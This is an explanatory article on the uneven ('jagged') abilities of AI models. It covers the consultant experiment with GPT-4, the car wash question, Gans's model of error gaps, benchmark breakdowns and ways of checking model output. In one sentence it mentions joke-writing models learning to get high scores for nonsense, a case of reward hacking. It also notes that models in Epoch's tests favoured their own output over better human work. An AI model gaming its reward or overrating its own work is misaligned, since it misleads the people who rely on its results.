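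The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion even when given all the material.

Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it.

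| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shoe: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brands: average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brands: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

People with GPT-4 also worked about 25% faster on the shoe tasks. On the brand case, they would have done better to ignore GPT-4, which they were free to do. They had just solved a similar case without AI, and their results could affect their bonuses. The GPT-4 group that received training did worst, although the difference between it and the other GPT-4 group could be due to chance.

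Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants couldn't easily tell which side of the frontier a task was on. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because nobody asked the consultants to predict where GPT-4 would fail. They also finished sooner, so some may have suspected a problem and not bothered to check. But they couldn't have spotted the errors from the quality of the writing. Graders who didn't know the correct answer found the arguments written with AI more coherent, even when the recommendation was wrong.

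The experiment included only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers chose because it was outside. So the experiment can't show how much of a consultant's work GPT-4 would have made worse, and it is weak evidence of what current models can do. Its evidence about people is probably less dated, since a well-written wrong answer is no easier to spot when it comes from a newer model.

### Why abilities are uneven

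Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes models' abilities "spike" in and around mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. He adds that human intelligence is jagged too, but in different places. In his account, evolution optimised human brains for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while companies optimise models to imitate text, solve puzzles and win users' approval.

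In an April post on X, Karpathy (2026) asked how the same model can reorganise a 100,000-line program and also tell you to walk to the car wash to wash your car. In the question behind this example, a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the car wash is so close, although the car has to be there.

In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, run by a software company in early 2026, only 11 models answered correctly on the first try, and five did so ten times out of ten. When the polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, 71.5% correctly chose to drive, about the same rate as GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten.

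The car wash question doesn't fit Karpathy's explanation well, because software could easily check the answer, just as it could check a letter count or a comparison of 9.11 with 9.9. Karpathy therefore adds that companies concentrate their training on tasks that bring in revenue, which car wash advice presumably doesn't. He cites chess as a precedent. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, attributes this to someone at OpenAI deciding to add a large amount of chess data to the training.

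He says he still isn't fully satisfied with this account, with good reason. Companies rarely publish what they train on, so "they didn't train for it" can explain almost any failure after the fact. The account is more useful for predicting where models will be strong than which simple question they will get wrong.

Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, adds that practice helps only if the practice environment behaves like the real one. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because, as one robotics executive put it, "the floor doesn't do anything". Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because small errors in simulating the grip can produce a technique that fails with a real hammer. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap.

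Mathematics and programming have almost no such gap, since a proof that passes a computer check in training is also valid outside it. But most office work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well. For example, checking whether a sales call succeeded is easy, but a model can't practise on a million real customers. If it practised on simulated ones, it might learn tricks that real customers would see through. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt most other professions in 2027 or 2028.

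Karpathy is more optimistic. He thinks almost any work can be made checkable to some extent, even writing, if a panel of models judges it. Whether he is right depends largely on how good the judges and simulations have to be. He also warns that joke-writing models can learn to get high scores for nonsense, which is a reason to side with Lee for now.

Neither argument explains the car wash very well, since there is nothing to simulate and little to practise. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) looks at how models use what they already know. In each of its 1,145 questions, a practical obstacle makes a plan impossible, but the numbers in the question make it look like a calculation. In one type, someone wants to fuel an electric car at a petrol station. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the obstacle and rejected the plan 54.8% of the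 time. Eight models did so less than 30% of the time.

These percentages don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had failed. When they removed the misleading setting and asked about the obstacle itself, the models could often supply the fact they had missed. Similarly, on questions about letter counts and decimals, open models' internal states contained better information than their answers.

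### Where the gaps are in late 2026

Mollick (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The remaining jaggedness was harder to describe, and he attributed part of it to taste and judgment.

Mollick asked the model, for example, to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, and he found no major errors when he checked it himself and with other AI models. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but it hadn't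 noticed any of them. Mollick isn't sure how much of this was the model's weakness and how much was his own failure to say what he wanted.

Fable did better when Mollick asked it for a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before the launch, so he doesn't know whether the model could have run the business with real customers.

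The research group Epoch AI ran a more systematic test. It gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. None met that standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

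This fits Mollick's experience, although his evidence is his own impression of one model and Epoch's comes from the work of a single organisation. Calling both failures holes also stretches the term. Most people can see that a website is boring, but picking out the key findings of a research project is hard for people too. A model that does it badly may simply be worse than an expert at a difficult task.

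Nor had simple errors disappeared everywhere. In a May 2026 retest, *The Carwash Test, Part II*, most models still failed the car wash question.

### Why average quality is a poor guide

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) works out what people lose from uneven ability when they can't see where a model is weak. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, represents every task as a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answer at some points, which are scattered at random with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between these points, it makes the best estimate it can from the answers on either side.

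Gans assumes that the correct answer changes along the line like a random walk, so estimates are less reliable farther from a known point. If a task is at distance *a* from the nearest known point on its left and *b* from the nearest one on its right, the expected squared error is

*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

The error is zero at each known point. In a gap of length *L* between two known points, it averages *L*/6 and peaks at *L*/4 in the middle.

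The average gap has length 1/λ, but a long gap contains more tasks than a short one, so a user's task is more likely to fall in a long gap. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates it with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across the bridge is on the long spans, so the average a person crossing it experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The effect is stronger with randomly scattered points, where the gap around a user's task averages 2/λ, twice the ordinary average. This doubles the average error from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ).

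Each user can tolerate some error, *q*, which is higher when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who doesn't know where the gaps are must either rely on the AI for everything or not use it at all. Gans's main result is that this user should rely on it only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). If users know where the gaps are, they can use the AI only where the error is below *q*, and they always get some benefit from it.

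Suppose λ is 1 and *q* is 1/4. The average error is 1/3, which is too high for the first user. But the error never exceeds 1/4 in gaps of length 1 or less, which contain about 26% of tasks. The second user can use the AI for all of those tasks, and also for tasks near the ends of longer gaps.

In this model, further training reduces errors, but performance remains uneven. Doubling λ halves the average gap, while long gaps are still just as long relative to short ones.

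The doubled error is a problem only for tests that count every gap equally. A test that samples tasks as users encounter them would measure the average error correctly, though it still wouldn't show where the errors are. Gans also assumes that the known points are random and that users' tasks are spread evenly, so his model can't be evidence that real holes are random. If companies train most heavily on what customers want, as Karpathy suggests, users should run into weak spots less often than Gans's model predicts.

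A made-up example with simpler arithmetic shows the value of finding a weak spot. Suppose Model A gets each of ten types of task right 95% of the time. Model B always gets nine of them right but gets the tenth right only half the time, so it also averages 95%. A job needs one task of each type, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. The table shows how often the job succeeds if a person who makes no mistakes can take over one task.

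| Who does the work | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model does all ten tasks | 60% | 50% |
| A person does one task, chosen at random | 63% | 55% |
| A person does the model's weakest task | 63% | 100% |

Someone who knows only the averages has no reason to prefer either model. B is somewhat worse without help, but it is far better for someone who knows its weak spot. A person can add 50 percentage points to B, and 45 of those depend on knowing which task to take over.

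### Testing and forecasting

Test results are therefore more useful when they show each type of task separately. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index of benchmark results, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields but found it bad at software engineering.

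Benchmarks may also miss a model's weak spots. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models for these benchmarks. Karpathy says he lost trust in benchmarks in 2025 for much the same reason, since models can practise anything that software can grade. A high score may therefore reflect practice on tasks very close to the test and be a poor guide to performance on slightly different tasks.

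A single correct answer is weak evidence too, since six of the 11 models that passed Opper's first test failed at least once in ten further runs. The instructions given with a question can matter even more. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the car wash question 20 times, and it was wrong every time. With instructions to spell out the situation and the goal before answering, it was right 85% of the time.

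In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method worked 100 times out of 100 on the newer Sonnet 4.6. But when the method was part of a real product's longer instructions, the model was right at most 30% of the time. A company that tests a fix by itself can easily misjudge how its product will behave.

People can just as easily conclude too much from a silly mistake. Karpathy points out that models that recommend walking to the car wash can also find zero-day vulnerabilities, security flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The car wash answer isn't evidence that a model lacks this more dangerous ability.

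Unreliability also hinders some uses much more than others. A model that works unattended has to get every step right, whereas someone using a model to look for a security flaw can try repeatedly and discard the failures. A model that is too unreliable to run a business can therefore still be good enough to help an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts will produce at least one success 99.9% of the time.

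### When checks help

A calculator or a short program helps once someone has correctly worked out what to calculate. It can show whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but it doesn't help with the car wash question, where the mistake is thinking the question is about distance.

Human checks work best when the checker goes back to the evidence. In the brand case, someone who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would have favoured the ones written with AI, whether or not they were right. Catching the mistake meant reading the interviews. That can take almost as long as doing the work, so it makes sense to save thorough checks for tasks where a mistake would be serious or where the model has failed before.

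Checking with a second model helps if the two tend to make different mistakes. They apparently do in letter counting, where Uzan and Pinter found almost no overlap in the questions that different models missed. But on the car wash question, 42 of the 53 models gave the same wrong answer on the first try, so a second opinion would usually have confirmed the mistake. Any of the five models that were right every time would have caught it, but a user would have needed to know which five those were.

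Asking a model to review its own work is even riskier, because the models in Epoch's tests preferred their own output to better human work. Self-review can still catch some kinds of error. Fable had other AI agents criticise every word of the Auden website and compare its claims with the sources. This may be why Mollick found no major errors, though he still had to tell Fable that the site was boring.
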